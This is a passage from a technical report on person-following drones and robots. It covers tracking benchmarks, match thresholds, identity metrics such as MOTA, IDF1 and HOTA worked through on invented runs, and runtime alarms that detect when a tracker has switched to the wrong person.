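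The 1% rate may not apply either. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, it is the rate for ordinary outsiders, and people in matching jackets would be wrongly accepted more often. On the other hand, those outsiders could be mistaken for any of dozens of people in the gallery, while a stranger seen by a drone that is looking only for the sister could be mistaken only for her.

### Robots that follow one person

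Several research groups have tested whether a robot can follow one designated person among others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TrackVLA*, built a simulated test called EVT-Bench, with 100 computer-generated people who walk around 804 indoor scenes at 1 to 1.5 metres per second. It has three tasks, each with 1,405 test runs:

- In *single-target tracking*, the robot gets a simple instruction such as "Follow the man".
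- In *distracted tracking*, other people are around and the instruction describes the target's appearance and clothes in detail.
- In *ambiguity tracking*, some of the others look exactly like the target, and the instruction is something like "Follow the first person you see".

A run succeeds if the robot ends it facing the target from a safe distance, usually 1 to 3 metres. TrackVLA, the model that came with the test, uses a large language model both to recognize people and to plan the robot's path. *TrackWAM* (Gong, Ying and colleagues, November 2026) reported much better results with a model less than a tenth of the size. This smaller model predicts where the target will be next and steers accordingly. The comparison also includes the drone follower by Sun and colleagues.

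| System | Single target | Distracted | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' drone follower | 33.2% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| TrackVLA | 85.1% | 57.6% | 50.2% |
| TrackWAM | 92.2% | 84.3% | 76.1% |

The drone follower had succeeded in 93% of its designers' simulated flights with lookalikes. Here it lost most of its advantage even when there was nobody else to follow, so the indoor scenes and the walking robot probably explain much of the drop. The ambiguity-tracking result is more encouraging. Appearance can't separate identical people, so TrackWAM must have relied on the target's position and movement. Those cues are useful when two riders cross in view, but less useful when the target has been hidden behind a barn for ten seconds.

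Small differences on this test mean little. *TrackVLA++* (2025) reports 74.0% on distracted tracking for an improved TrackVLA, while Gong and colleagues list the same system at 66.5%. In *TRACE*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that a fault in the published scoring program carries information over from one run to the next. Fixing it moved scores on the two harder tasks by several points. Even with the fix, success rates for an unchanged system varied by up to 2.7 points between evaluations, which is more than TrackWAM's 1.7-point lead over its closest rival on distracted tracking.

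The success rate also doesn't show whether a failed robot followed the wrong person or nobody. Lyu and colleagues examined the failures of their own small tracker and found that most were early losses from which it never recovered. That suggests goal abandonment is the bigger problem, at least for this tracker. But the simulator supplied the boxes around people and marked which one was the target, so the tracker had less opportunity to confuse one person with another than a real robot would.

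Gong and colleagues also built a harder test, ForkTrack-Bench, with more realistic scenes. TrackWAM succeeded in only 49.0% of the test's single-target runs. In two of the scenes, they varied the colours of other people's clothes in five steps, from closely matching the target's to very different. TrackWAM generally did better when the colours differed more.

They then put the model on a four-legged robot and ran 15 trials. It succeeded in four of five indoors, all five on an outdoor walkway and three of five in crowds. Three out of five is weak evidence, compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. LightNav-0, which had performed similarly in simulation, succeeded in only one of its 15 trials. It took over a third of a second to process each image, which may have been too slow to follow a moving person.

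*TPT-Bench* (Ye, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives a better picture of long pursuits. People pushed a cart of cameras and sensors behind volunteers through canteens, markets and metro stations, making 48 recordings of about six and a half minutes each. On average, the volunteer disappears 45 times per recording, usually for less than six seconds, and about ten other people are in view while the volunteer is gone. A system with an independent 95% chance of finding the volunteer again after each disappearance would have about a 10% chance of succeeding all 45 times.

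They scored trackers by *precision*, the share of the tracker's boxes that are on the target, and *recall*, the share of frames showing the target in which the tracker finds it. Both depend on the threshold. With the threshold set to maximize a score that combines the two, the best tracker reached 66.1 out of 100. With a threshold strict enough to avoid every false box, its recall fell to 16.3%, or roughly 54 of the 332 seconds that the volunteers are in view in an average recording.

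The 16.3% is low partly because a badly placed box on the right person can also count as false. The comparison leaves out trackers based on SAM 2, and newer programs may well do better. But a real robot would have to choose its threshold in advance, while the researchers could use the correct answers to find the strictest necessary one.

### Where to set the threshold

A strict threshold often stops the pursuit, and a loose one lets the drone switch to the wrong person without a warning. The right choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Let $p$ be the probability that the candidate is the sister, $C_w$ the cost of following the wrong person and $C_s$ the cost of rejecting her when she is there. Accepting is the better choice when $(1-p)\,C_w < p\,C_s$, which means

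$$p > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_s}$$

If following the wrong rider would waste five minutes of the operator's filming and an unnecessary stop would waste one minute of her time, the drone should accept a match if it is more than 5/6 (83%) likely to be correct. Giving medicine to the wrong person might be a thousand times worse than a delay, so a hospital robot should require a probability of 99.9%. A strict threshold also makes sense for a police face search, where *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* warns that a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. A looser threshold is fine for a film-maker who would be almost as happy with another rider from the same group.

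A similarity of 0.84 is not an 84% probability, and what it means depends on who else could be there. Suppose a threshold accepts the sister 90% of the time and any other rider 5% of the time. On an empty lane, where a rider leaving the barn is her nine times out of ten, an accepted rider is her with probability

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.05} \approx 0.99$$

In a group of ten riders who could each equally well be her, the same calculation for one accepted rider gives 0.67. This is below the film-maker's required 83%, which the first result would meet. A drone should therefore use a stricter threshold for accepting a match in a crowd or after a long absence, even if mistakes would be no worse for the operator than before.

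Misses caused by strict matching add up quickly. If a drone missed the sister 29.1% of the time, as the better method did on LTCC, it would miss her at least once in 64% of flights with three absences. After one bad picture, though, it can hover and check the next few seconds of video for a clearer view, or ask the operator to confirm a candidate. Waiting gives it more chances to recognize her, but also to accept a stranger.

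Training a robot to be more persistent doesn't solve this. Lyu and colleagues rewarded their tracker for staying with its target but didn't change the part that recognizes people, so the training could affect how long the robot followed someone but not whom it identified as the target. On distracted tracking, the success rate rose from 41.4% to 44.0%, but the collision rate rose from 11.0% to 13.8%.

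A small added program cut collisions to 9.8%. It estimates the risk of a collision from 84 measurements, including how clearly the best match beats the second best. When the risk is high, the robot keeps turning as planned but cuts its forward speed to a quarter. This changed fewer than 2% of its movements, and success rose further, to 46.0%. Slowing the robot just as often at random moments didn't have the same effect. When a match is doubtful, a drone could similarly keep the rider in view from further back until it has a better look.

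## Scoring a tracker on identity

A drone that keeps both riders in view can track them and give each a label, say 1 for the sister and 2 for the other cyclist. It then follows whoever carries label 1, so if that label moves to the other cyclist, the drone follows the wrong person. Researchers who track crowds, football players or farm animals have the same problem with many labels at once, and they have developed several scores for it. The scores are useful for comparing trackers, but a drone whose tracker scores high may still end up following the wrong person.

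Three invented runs show why. Each has 100 frames with both riders in view, and the tracker draws a perfect box around each rider in every frame. It makes mistakes only with the labels:

- In run A, the labels change places after frame 60 and stay that way.
- In run B, the labels change places for frames 46 to 55 and then change back.
- In run C, the labels change places after frame 95 and stay that way.

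Suppose the drone is carrying a tyre repair kit and drops it beside the rider with label 1 at frame 100. The sister gets the kit in run B, but the other cyclist gets it in runs A and C.

### Counting label changes

An *identity switch* happens when a real object's label changes. *MOTChallenge 2015* (2015), which describes a widely used set of test videos, counts a switch whenever a target's track differs from its last known track. Runs A and C have two switches each, because each rider changes labels once. Run B has four, because each rider changes labels and then changes back.

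*Fragmentation* has two meanings. In *Deep Learning in Video Multi-Object Tracking* (2019), it means that tracking of a real object stops and later resumes. The three runs have no fragmentations in this sense, since the boxes never disappear. But *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking* (Ristani, Solera and colleagues, 2016) uses the word for an identity switch, so anyone comparing published counts has to check the definition.

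Bernardin and Stiefelhagen (2008), in *Evaluating Multiple Object Tracking Performance*, combined switches with two other kinds of error in a score called *multiple object tracking accuracy* (MOTA):

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{FN + FP + IDSW}{GT}$$

$FN$ is the number of objects the tracker missed, added up over all frames, and $FP$ is the number of boxes it drew where there was no object. $IDSW$ is the number of identity switches, and $GT$ is the number of boxes a perfect tracker would draw. In the example, $GT$ is 2 × 100 = 200, and the tracker has no misses or false boxes. Runs A and C therefore score 1 − 2/200 = 0.99, and run B scores 1 − 4/200 = 0.98.

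MOTA mainly measures how well a tracker finds every object in every frame. A wrong label lowers the score by the same amount whether it lasts for one frame or for the rest of the video, and correcting it lowers the score by that amount again, so the only run that ends well has the lowest score. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) warns against using the number of switches to judge how well a tracker keeps identities, for the same two reasons.

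In practice, identity switches barely affect MOTA. Bernardin and Stiefelhagen report that two systems in a 2007 contest in tracking people at meetings had almost the same MOTA, 59.66% and 59.62%, although one made 1,139 label mistakes and the other 518. The organizers already thought that label mistakes should count for more. The problem remained in April 2020, when Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, looked at the ten best trackers on a standard set of pedestrian videos. On average, misses and false boxes outnumbered identity switches by about 99 to 1.

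MOTA can also fail to penalize the mistake the operator fears. Suppose the drone tracks only one rider, but the scorers have marked both. If its box stays on the sister for all 100 frames, it misses the other cyclist 100 times and scores 0.50. If the box jumps to the other cyclist after frame 60, it misses the other cyclist 60 times and the sister 40 times, and still scores 0.50. Neither rider is ever given two different labels, so MOTA counts no identity switch. Luiten and colleagues call this movement of a label to a new object an *ID transfer*, and point out that a tracker could raise its MOTA by joining different people's tracks.

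*Discriminative and Efficient Label Propagation on Complementary Graphs for Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) similarly distinguishes a tracker that starts following another object from one that loses an object and later gives it a new label, and treats the first mistake as worse. For the drone, the first is a referent switch and the second is goal abandonment, because nobody carries label 1 any more.

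### IDF1 and the time spent on the right person

Ristani and colleagues argue that some users care less about how often a tracker makes a mistake than about how much of the time it identifies people correctly. They imagine airport security following a suspect from the lobby to the gate. One tracker changes the suspect's label at the security checkpoint and never changes it back, so the original label is on the suspect for 67% of the route. Another switches between two labels seven times, but the original label is on the suspect for 83% of the route. Counting switches favours the first tracker, but security would rather have the second because it leads them to the suspect at the gate.

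Their score, *IDF1*, pairs each real person with at most one label for the whole video. The scorer chooses the pairing after the run, in whatever way gives the fewest errors. A box is then correct only if it is on the person paired with its label:

$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{2\,IDTP}{2\,IDTP + IDFP + IDFN}$$

$IDTP$ is the number of correct boxes. $IDFP$ is the number of other boxes the tracker drew, and $IDFN$ is the number of times a real person lacked a box with their own label. A wrong label therefore adds one to each of the last two. In run A, the best pairing is label 1 with the sister and label 2 with the other cyclist, which makes 60 frames correct for each rider:

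$$\frac{2 \times 120}{2 \times 120 + 80 + 80} = 0.60$$

The same calculation gives 0.90 for run B, with 90 correct frames per rider, and 0.95 for run C. In these runs, IDF1 is the share of frames with the right labels.

Counting how often a person's label changes is a poor substitute for measuring the share of their track that has the right label. When Ristani and colleagues tested their own tracker on 85 minutes of video from eight cameras on a university campus, the correlation between the two measures was only −0.24.

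IDF1 can penalize a tracker for finding a lost target again. Suppose a tracker follows the sister for 50 frames, loses her, and finds her again under a new label for the remaining 50. It scores 0.50, because all the boxes with the new label count as errors. If it had never found her again, it would have scored 0.67. Luiten and colleagues object to this because a self-driving car needs to detect a pedestrian whatever the label. The objection matters less for a drone that follows label 1, because the drone loses the sister in both cases.

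### HOTA and its two parts

*Higher order tracking accuracy* (HOTA), introduced by Luiten and colleagues, separates finding objects from keeping their identities, then gives the two equal weight. The detection part is

$$\text{DetA} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN + FP}$$

where $TP$ is the number of boxes that match a real object, whatever their labels. It rewards finding every object without drawing extra boxes, and it equals 1 in all three runs.

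The association part checks each matched box $c$ against the whole video:

$$A(c) = \frac{TPA(c)}{TPA(c) + FNA(c) + FPA(c)}, \qquad \text{AssA} = \frac{1}{TP}\sum_c A(c)$$

For a box with label 1 on the sister, $TPA$ is the number of frames in which label 1 is on her. $FNA$ is the number in which she has a different label or no box, and $FPA$ is the number in which label 1 is on something else. AssA is the average over all matched boxes, so it rewards long stretches in which one label and one person stay together. The two parts combine as

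$$\text{HOTA} = \sqrt{\text{DetA} \times \text{AssA}}$$

In run A, label 1 is on the sister for 60 frames. She has label 2 for the other 40, while label 1 is on the other cyclist. Each of the first 60 boxes on her therefore gets 60/(60 + 40 + 40) = 0.429. In the last 40 frames she has label 2, and each box gets 40/(40 + 60 + 60) = 0.25. The other cyclist's boxes give the same numbers, so

$$\text{AssA} = 0.6 \times 0.429 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.357, \qquad \text{HOTA} = \sqrt{1 \times 0.357} = 0.60$$

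In run B, 90 frames each score 90/(90 + 10 + 10) = 0.818 and the other 10 each score 10/(10 + 90 + 90) = 0.053, so AssA is 0.742 and HOTA is 0.86. In run C, 95 frames each score 95/105 = 0.905 and the other 5 each score 5/195 = 0.026, so AssA is 0.861 and HOTA is 0.93.

With real boxes, the result also depends on how much a box must overlap the true one to count as a match. MOTA normally uses a threshold of 0.5. HOTA averages over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, so it also rewards precise boxes. If two riders' true boxes overlap by 0.6 as they pass each other, as in the earlier example, and the scorers have marked only the sister, a perfect box on the other cyclist counts as correct at 12 of the 19 thresholds.

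AssA can be split further into *association recall*, which falls when one person's track is divided among several labels, and *association precision*, which falls when one label covers several people. Precision is closer to what the operator cares about, because it falls when label 1 moves to somebody else. The tracker with the highest HOTA in April 2020 had a precision of 70.2 out of 100 and a recall of 52.8, so it seems to have lost labels more often than it moved them to the wrong person.

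### A better score and the wrong rider

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity switches | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| MOTA | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| IDF1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| AssA | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| HOTA | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Who gets the repair kit | The other cyclist | The sister | The other cyclist |

Run C beats run B on every score, but in run C the drone delivers the kit to the wrong person. IDF1 and HOTA measure how much of the video has consistent labels, and run C has five more good frames than run B. Neither score gives extra weight to the frame in which the drone acts.

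Luiten and colleagues recognize that HOTA isn't ideal for live use, because the score for each box depends partly on later frames. They propose an online version that uses only the frames up to the current one. The three runs score 0.81, 0.90 and 0.98 on this version, so run C still has the highest score.

Suppose that in a fourth run the labels swap after frame 5 and stay swapped. The drone follows the wrong rider for 95 of the 100 frames, but the run gets the same MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA as run C. IDF1 pairs label 1 with the other cyclist because that pairing gives the fewest errors, and HOTA doesn't depend on which rider had label 1 first. This is reasonable if the labels are arbitrary numbers assigned by the tracker. But the operator clicked on the sister, so label 1 should belong to her.

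Scorers can fix this by marking only the designated person and judging only the box meant to be on her. HOTA then becomes the number of correct frames divided by the total of correct frames, misses and false boxes. Run C scores 95/(95 + 5 + 5) = 0.90, while the run that goes wrong after frame 5 scores 5/(5 + 95 + 95) = 0.03. However, Run C, which ends on the wrong person, still scores higher than Run B, which ends on the right person but scores only 0.82.

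Another advantage of marking one person is that MOTA then penalizes following the wrong thing more than following nothing. If the drone loses the sister for the last 40 frames and reports no target, it has 40 misses and a MOTA of 0.60. If it follows a hedge or another rider instead, it has 40 misses and 40 false boxes, and its MOTA is 0.20. Bernardin and Stiefelhagen intended this, and say that a tracker that fails to find a lecturer for half a video is arguably better than one that spends the same time tracking an empty blackboard.

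### Planting errors to test the scores

In *CHOTA*, Kaiser, Ulman and Rosenhahn (2024) tested how known mistakes change a tracker's scores. They started with the correct tracks for videos of living cells and scored them as if a program had produced them, which gave a perfect result. Then they added random errors of one kind at a time, such as false boxes, missed cells or identity switches, and recalculated every score. They repeated each test at least ten times with the errors in different places.

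MOTA fell by the same amount for every switch. IDF1 and HOTA varied slightly with where the switches occurred, because a new switch sometimes restored the original label. This variation is useful, since a tracker that returns to the right cell has done better than one that doesn't. The main score in the Cell Tracking Challenge stayed close to its maximum despite many identity switches, because it is based on how much editing a person would need to do to repair the tracks, and a single switch takes little editing.

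The team also scored a leading program, EmbedTrack, on nine sets of cell videos. The contest's main score was between 0.91 and 0.98 on all of them. A score for complete tracks, which credits a cell only if the program never misses it or changes its label, was between 0.02 and 0.57. A program can therefore get nearly every step right and still fail to follow most cells from beginning to end. Missed cells and faulty tracking of cell divisions probably explain much of the gap between the two scores, so the gap doesn't measure how often the program switched cells.

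A biologist may click on a cell that later divides, so a score also needs a rule for whether the daughter cells are the same target. HOTA treats the two daughters as new objects. CHOTA, the score that Kaiser and colleagues propose, counts the mother and each daughter as parts of the same track, but doesn't count the daughters as the same as each other. When they removed every link between mothers and daughters, CHOTA fell to about 0.50, while the contest's main score hardly changed.

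Their experiment measured the effect of adding more and more errors in random places. It didn't test whether a score could distinguish a switch that the tracker later corrected from one that lasted until the end, which is the difference between runs B and C.

Papers also define "identity switch" differently. Kaiser and colleagues use it for a label that moves to a different cell, which Luiten and colleagues call an ID transfer. The two definitions give the same count when two riders exchange labels, but different counts when a label moves to a person who had none.

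### What recent benchmarks report

HOTA is now the usual main score. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) says benchmarks often use it because it covers both detection and identity. It was the primary score for *GTATrack* (2026), which won SoccerTrack 2025, a contest in tracking football players. *Same Scene, Different Story* (2026), a November study of robot perception, reports HOTA along with MOTA and the number of identity switches.

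Researchers who track lookalikes pay more attention to the identity scores. *VLA-ReID* (2026) describes a method for tracking very similar objects. It uses HOTA as its main score but emphasizes IDF1 and the association part of HOTA, because detection errors often dominate MOTA. In one frame with 33 detected objects, the method moved the correct match from fifth place to first.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends reporting IDF1 or HOTA alongside MOTA, and showing video of what happens when targets cross or disappear behind something. This is good advice for a drone designer, because video of run C would show the label moving to the other cyclist in the last second, even though the scores are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.93.

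### Scores for a single pursuit

Averages work well for surveillance and statistics. A shop measuring how long customers spend in each aisle can tolerate a few exchanged labels, and their timing doesn't much matter. The drone with the repair kit needs a different kind of score because it acts once and can't undo the action.

The three scores below are proposals made in this report, not standard measures. Let $g$ be the person the operator designated, $r(t)$ whoever the system is pursuing in frame $t$, and $T$ the frame in which the system acts.

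**Right referent at action** is the share of runs that pass, where a run passes if $r(T) = g$. Testers should separate failures that ended on the wrong person from those that ended with no target, because a drone with no target can keep the kit.

The **time to the first uncorrected switch** is the number of frames from the hand-off to that switch. A switch is uncorrected if the system doesn't return to $g$ before it acts. If a run has no such switch, testers should keep it in the results and record that it lasted $T$ frames without one.

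The **share of switches reported** is the fraction of switches from $g$ to something else in which the system reported a problem before acting. A return to $g$ doesn't count as another switch.

In the example, the tracker never reports a problem, so the results are:

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right referent at frame 100 | No | Yes | No |
| Frames to the first uncorrected switch | 60 | None in 100 | 95 |
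| Switches reported | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Run B now comes first, but it scored 0 of 1, so the operator would have had no warning if the drone had acted during the ten bad frames. If the drone had dropped the kit at frame 50, runs A and C would have passed and run B would have failed. So testers have to choose $T$ to match the job, and for some jobs they should try several values.

If the action is equally likely to come at any frame, the chance that the right person has label 1 is the share of frames in which she has it, which is 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95 for runs A, B and C. These are the runs' IDF1 scores. An average is therefore the right score when the system is equally likely to act at any moment, but a poor one when the action comes at the end or a particular event triggers it. For example, a drone that acts when the rider stops may be acting just after she has met up with other riders,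 when a switch is more likely than usual.

The third score would be easy to cheat if it were published alone. A tracker that reports a problem in every frame catches every switch, but the operator would soon ignore its reports. Testers should publish the number of false alarms per hour next to this score.

Parts of this proposal have precedents. Bernardin and Stiefelhagen considered pairing each person with the first label they received, as a click does, and counting every later frame that broke the pairing as an error. They decided against it because the penalty for a single switch would then depend on when it happened. That is a drawback when comparing trackers that all make many mistakes, but in a pursuit the timing matters. The airport example is also similar to this proposal, since it ends in an arrest. But IDF1 would give the second tracker the same 83% if its errors all came at the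 end and the police arrested the wrong person at the gate.

Evaluators could calculate the first two scores on existing benchmarks without new annotation, because the benchmarks already include each person's correct identity in every frame. Evaluators could treat each person in turn as the designated target, note which label the tracker gives that person at the start, and check who has that label at the end. The third score would require trackers to output a warning as well as boxes.

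### Why the standard scores are still useful

Researchers designed MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA to compare trackers, not to show whether a single pursuit will succeed. Bernardin and Stiefelhagen wanted a few simple numbers that could rank many systems on many kinds of video. They also said that the importance of each kind of error depends on the application, and the contest published misses, false boxes and label mistakes separately. Dendorfer, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *MOTChallenge*, say that leaderboards "should not be over-claimed" but are often the most objective measure available. It seems unfair to fault these scores for not predicting who gets the repair kit, since they were not designed for that.

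HOTA also matches expert judgement fairly well. Luiten and colleagues showed people pairs of six-second clips from trackers that two scores ranked differently. Researchers who work on tracking several objects sided with HOTA over MOTA 79% of the time, and over IDF1 86%. The clips showed each label's path as a coloured trail, which made switches easy to spot. In an earlier study, *Tracking the Trackers* (2017), identity switches had little effect on which tracker people thought was better, and MOTA matched their judgements best. The two studies used different scores and displays, so they don't necessarily conflict. But the drone operator sees only a box, with no trail to reveal a switch.

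The strongest practical argument for averages is that they need far fewer test runs. Every frame contributes to IDF1 or HOTA, whereas each run adds only one pass or fail to the share of runs with the right referent at action. Suppose one tracker ends on the right person in 90% of runs and another in 95%. A tester would need about 430 runs of each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With IDF1 or HOTA, a much smaller test might be enough to choose the better tracker, although it could favour one that tends to fail at the end.

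Certifying a tracker also takes many runs. A tracker that delivers the kit to the wrong person in 1% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test runs without a mistake, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. So 300 perfect runs would only just support a claim that a tracker is right 99% of the time, and only for flights like those in the test. If no test run included a second cyclist in a dark jacket, the results would provide very little evidence of how the tracker would perform on a flight with one.

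## Noticing a switch while the system is running

Testing can show how often a tracker goes wrong, but the operator also needs to know whether it has gone wrong on the current flight. Nobody marks the sister's true position during the flight, so the drone has to check its own tracking. It usually relies on the tracker's confidence, which can be high again once the target model consists mostly of views of the other cyclist.

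A single low confidence reading is weak evidence of a switch, because confidence also dips when the sister rides through shade or turns her head. An alarm that reacted to every dip would go off too often, so a useful one has to combine readings from many frames.

### Adding up evidence

In *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans describe an alarm that does this and also limits false alarms. The designer chooses a signal $M_t$ between 0 and 1 that measures the tracking quality in each frame, and a tolerance $\epsilon$, the lowest acceptable quality. The evidence of a failure, $X_t$, starts at 1, and each frame multiplies it by a new factor:

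$$X_t = X_{t-1}\,\bigl[1 + \lambda_t(\epsilon - M_t)\bigr]$$

When the signal is below the tolerance, the factor is above 1 and the evidence grows. The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 10. The *betting rate* $\lambda_t$ sets how much each frame affects the evidence.

The name comes from gambling. A gambler starts with 1 euro and bets in every frame that the quality will be below the tolerance. If the expected quality never drops below the tolerance, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler will have at most 1 euro on average, whenever they stop. The chance of ever reaching 10 euros is then at most 10%, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at 10 euros would average more than 1 euro. This limit on false alarms covers the whole flight, however long it lasts. A simple threshold with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each frame would raise about 180 false alarms in ten minutes.

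With a tolerance of 0.55 and a betting rate of 0.9, just under the highest rate the method allows, a signal of 0.25 multiplies the evidence by 1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 1.27 each frame. The evidence reaches 8.6 after nine frames and 10.9 after ten, so the alarm sounds within about a third of a second. A signal of 0.8, which a tracker might produce when it tracks the wrong object with high confidence, multiplies the evidence by 0.775 and so shrinks it.

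A fixed rate would make the alarm slow after a good stretch. One second at 0.8 would shrink the evidence to about 0.0005, and it would then take 42 frames at 0.25 to reach 10. The method therefore adjusts the rate during the flight. One version uses

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\epsilon - \mu}{\sigma^2 + (\epsilon - \mu)^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the recent signals, and any negative result becomes 0. While tracking is good, the mean is above the tolerance, so the rate is 0 and the evidence stays where it is. But the mean also takes time to fall after a failure. If the signal has been 0.8 and drops to 0.25, a two-second average needs 28 frames to fall below 0.55, and the alarm sounds about 40 frames after the drop.

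### What the experiment measured

Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans tested the alarm with two older trackers, KCF and SiamFC. They used 50 videos from each of four collections and ran every video 50 more times with slight random noise. The false alarm rate stayed within the guaranteed limit of 10%. It was 6 to 8% on the OTB-100 collection and zero on GOT-10k.

The mean delay between a failure and its alarm was about 26 to 45 frames on OTB-100 and 102 to 178 on LaSOT, where targets tend to move more slowly and the quality falls more gradually. A few very long delays raised these averages. At 30 frames a second, the LaSOT delays last 3.4 to 5.9 seconds, enough time for the cyclists to travel 27 to 47 metres.

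These results all used the object's true position, which a drone in flight doesn't have. The signal came from a version of intersection over union that also reflects how far apart two boxes are:

$$\text{GIoU} = \text{IoU} - \frac{\text{area of } H \text{ outside both boxes}}{\text{area of } H}$$

$H$ is the smallest rectangle around both boxes, and the researchers rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the tracker's box is on the other cyclist, both riders' boxes are 40 pixels wide and the gap between them is 80 pixels. The boxes don't overlap and half of $H$ is empty, so GIoU is −0.5 and the signal is 0.25. But when the riders are passing each other and the centers of their boxes are 10 pixels apart, the signal is 0.8, even though the tracker's box is on the wrong person. Even if the alarm uses the target's true position, it can't react to the switch until the riders separate.

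The researchers also used this signal to define a true failure, as the point where it stays below the tolerance for two seconds. The experiment therefore shows how quickly the alarm reacts to a bad signal, but not whether the signals available in flight would turn bad after a switch.

### When the signal recovers on the wrong rider

When true positions are not available, the method can take its signal from the tracker. One option is *peak correlation*, the highest similarity to the target anywhere in the search area. Another is *certainty gain*, which divides the newest peak by the average of the last ten so that one tolerance can suit both easy and difficult videos.

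Suppose the peak is 0.8 on the sister and 0.6 on the other cyclist. In the first frame after a switch, certainty gain falls to 0.77. The average then falls as more frames show the other cyclist, so certainty gain is back at 1 after ten frames. With the paper's tolerance of 0.95 and the highest rate it allows, the evidence would rise only from 1 to about 1.5, so one lasting drop of this size would never set off the alarm. Several separate drops can set it off, as they did in the example where peak correlation missed the drift.

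Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans recognize that a tracker can lock onto a different object and seem to recover, but they leave tests with target switching to later work. The 10% limit would still hold after a switch, but it applies only to false alarms. If the signal settled at 0.8 on the other cyclist, the alarm could fail to go off for the rest of the flight.

### Comparing seven signals

In *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation*, Bundele, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) present VIGIL, a program that monitors SAM 3 with seven signals and doesn't need the target's true position while it runs. They measured how well each signal separates failures from good tracking on SA-V, a collection of test videos. Each score in the table is the chance that a random failing frame looks more suspicious by that signal than a random good one, so guessing would score 0.5.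 SeC is a tracker built on SAM 2.1 with a retrained memory.

| Signal | SAM 3 | SAM 2.1 | SeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted overlap of the chosen mask | 0.835 | 0.833 | 0.752 |
| Predicted presence of the target | 0.841 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Confidence of the recent frames in memory | 0.826 | 0.823 | 0.745 |
| Agreement among the three candidate masks | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.748 |
| Likeness to the target in the first frame | 0.826 | 0.802 | 0.816 |
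| Agreement with a mask drawn from trusted frames only | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.844 |
| Finding the target in the first frame from the current view | 0.764 | 0.778 | 0.802 |
| All seven combined | 0.868 | 0.860 | 0.878 |

Confidence detects failures fairly well on SAM 3, presumably because most failures lower it. But these failures include poor outlines and drift onto the background, so the scores don't show how well any signal detects a clean switch to a lookalike. On SeC, the three signals that use the first frame score higher than the other four.

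Checking whether the candidate masks agree probably adds little to checking the confidence score. Agreement and confidence have similar scores on all three trackers, and Gebremedhin and colleagues found that the masks disagree more as confidence falls. When two riders are side by side, one mask may cover the first rider and another the second, and DAM4SAM uses such masks to choose which frames to remember. But after a switch, once the riders have separated, all three masks may agree on the wrong rider.

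VIGIL averages its signals in two groups and uses the higher average as its score, where 0 means no sign of trouble. It adds any amount above 0.15 to a running total. When the total reaches 3, which would take ten frames at a steady score of 0.45, a larger model inspects the track, but only if the current frame still looks suspicious and the mask has suddenly grown or shrunk by about a fifth. Because of the mask condition, VIGIL could miss a clean switch between two riders of the same size. Without that condition, it caught 7 percentage points more of the lasting failures but needed 40% more inspections.

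On SA-V, VIGIL inspected 86% of the failures that lasted at least a second, nearly all of them within a second of their start. The same number of inspections at random times would have reached 72%, so choosing when to inspect added only 14 percentage points. On SeCVOS, which has many scene changes, VIGIL reached only 76% of lasting failures, compared with 91% for inspections at regular intervals, although more of VIGIL's inspections fell on actual failures.

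Many of the failures VIGIL caught were losses an operator could have seen, because SAM 3 showed no mask. When Bundele and colleagues removed the part that looks for the target while the mask is missing, the share of lasting failures caught fell by 24 percentage points across three collections. VIGIL has no guaranteed limit on false alarms, and 56% of its inspections on SA-V were of frames where tracking was fine. Computing the signals took 18 milliseconds a frame, more than half of the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second.

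### Comparing with the operator's frame

The operator's marked frame still shows the sister even after the tracker's recent memory has filled with the other cyclist. For one of VIGIL's checks, SAM 3 draws a second mask using only trusted frames, which at first means only the operator's. If the usual mask is on the other cyclist and the second is on the sister, they won't overlap, which can reveal a switch long after it happened. But if the sister has taken off her jacket, the operator's frame may match the other cyclist better, and both masks could be on the wrong person.

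Another check works in the opposite direction, searching the frame where the operator chose the target for the rider the drone is now following. If the drone has switched to the other cyclist and that cyclist was also in the operator's frame, the check should match that cyclist instead of the sister and reveal the switch. If the sister was alone in that frame, the check may match her because her jacket is similar, and so pass despite the switch. An operator can make this check more useful by choosing the target while both riders are in the picture.

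*STORM* (2025) describes a tracker that compares the current view with several clean earlier views and reports a loss only if the match stays poor. Its tests included swapping in pictures of other objects. Using several views makes a false alarm less likely when the sister turns round. On a real flight, though, the program would have to collect most of these views without the operator, and some could show the wrong rider.

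The trusted frames can also become unreliable. When VIGIL corrects SAM 3, the corrected frame becomes a trusted frame alongside the operator's. In *VOS-Agent* (2026), a box from a second tracker can become a reference in the same way. If the correction is wrong, later checks compare the track with a picture of the wrong rider. A designer could avoid this by running the checks against a separate copy of the operator's frame.

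### Tracking backwards

An older check follows the target forwards and then backwards to see whether it returns to where it started. *Benchmarking Online Object Trackers for Underwater Robot Position Locking Applications* (2025) describes MedianFlow, a tracker that does this with many points inside the box. MedianFlow measures how far each point ends up from its start, discards the worst half and uses the rest to place the next box.

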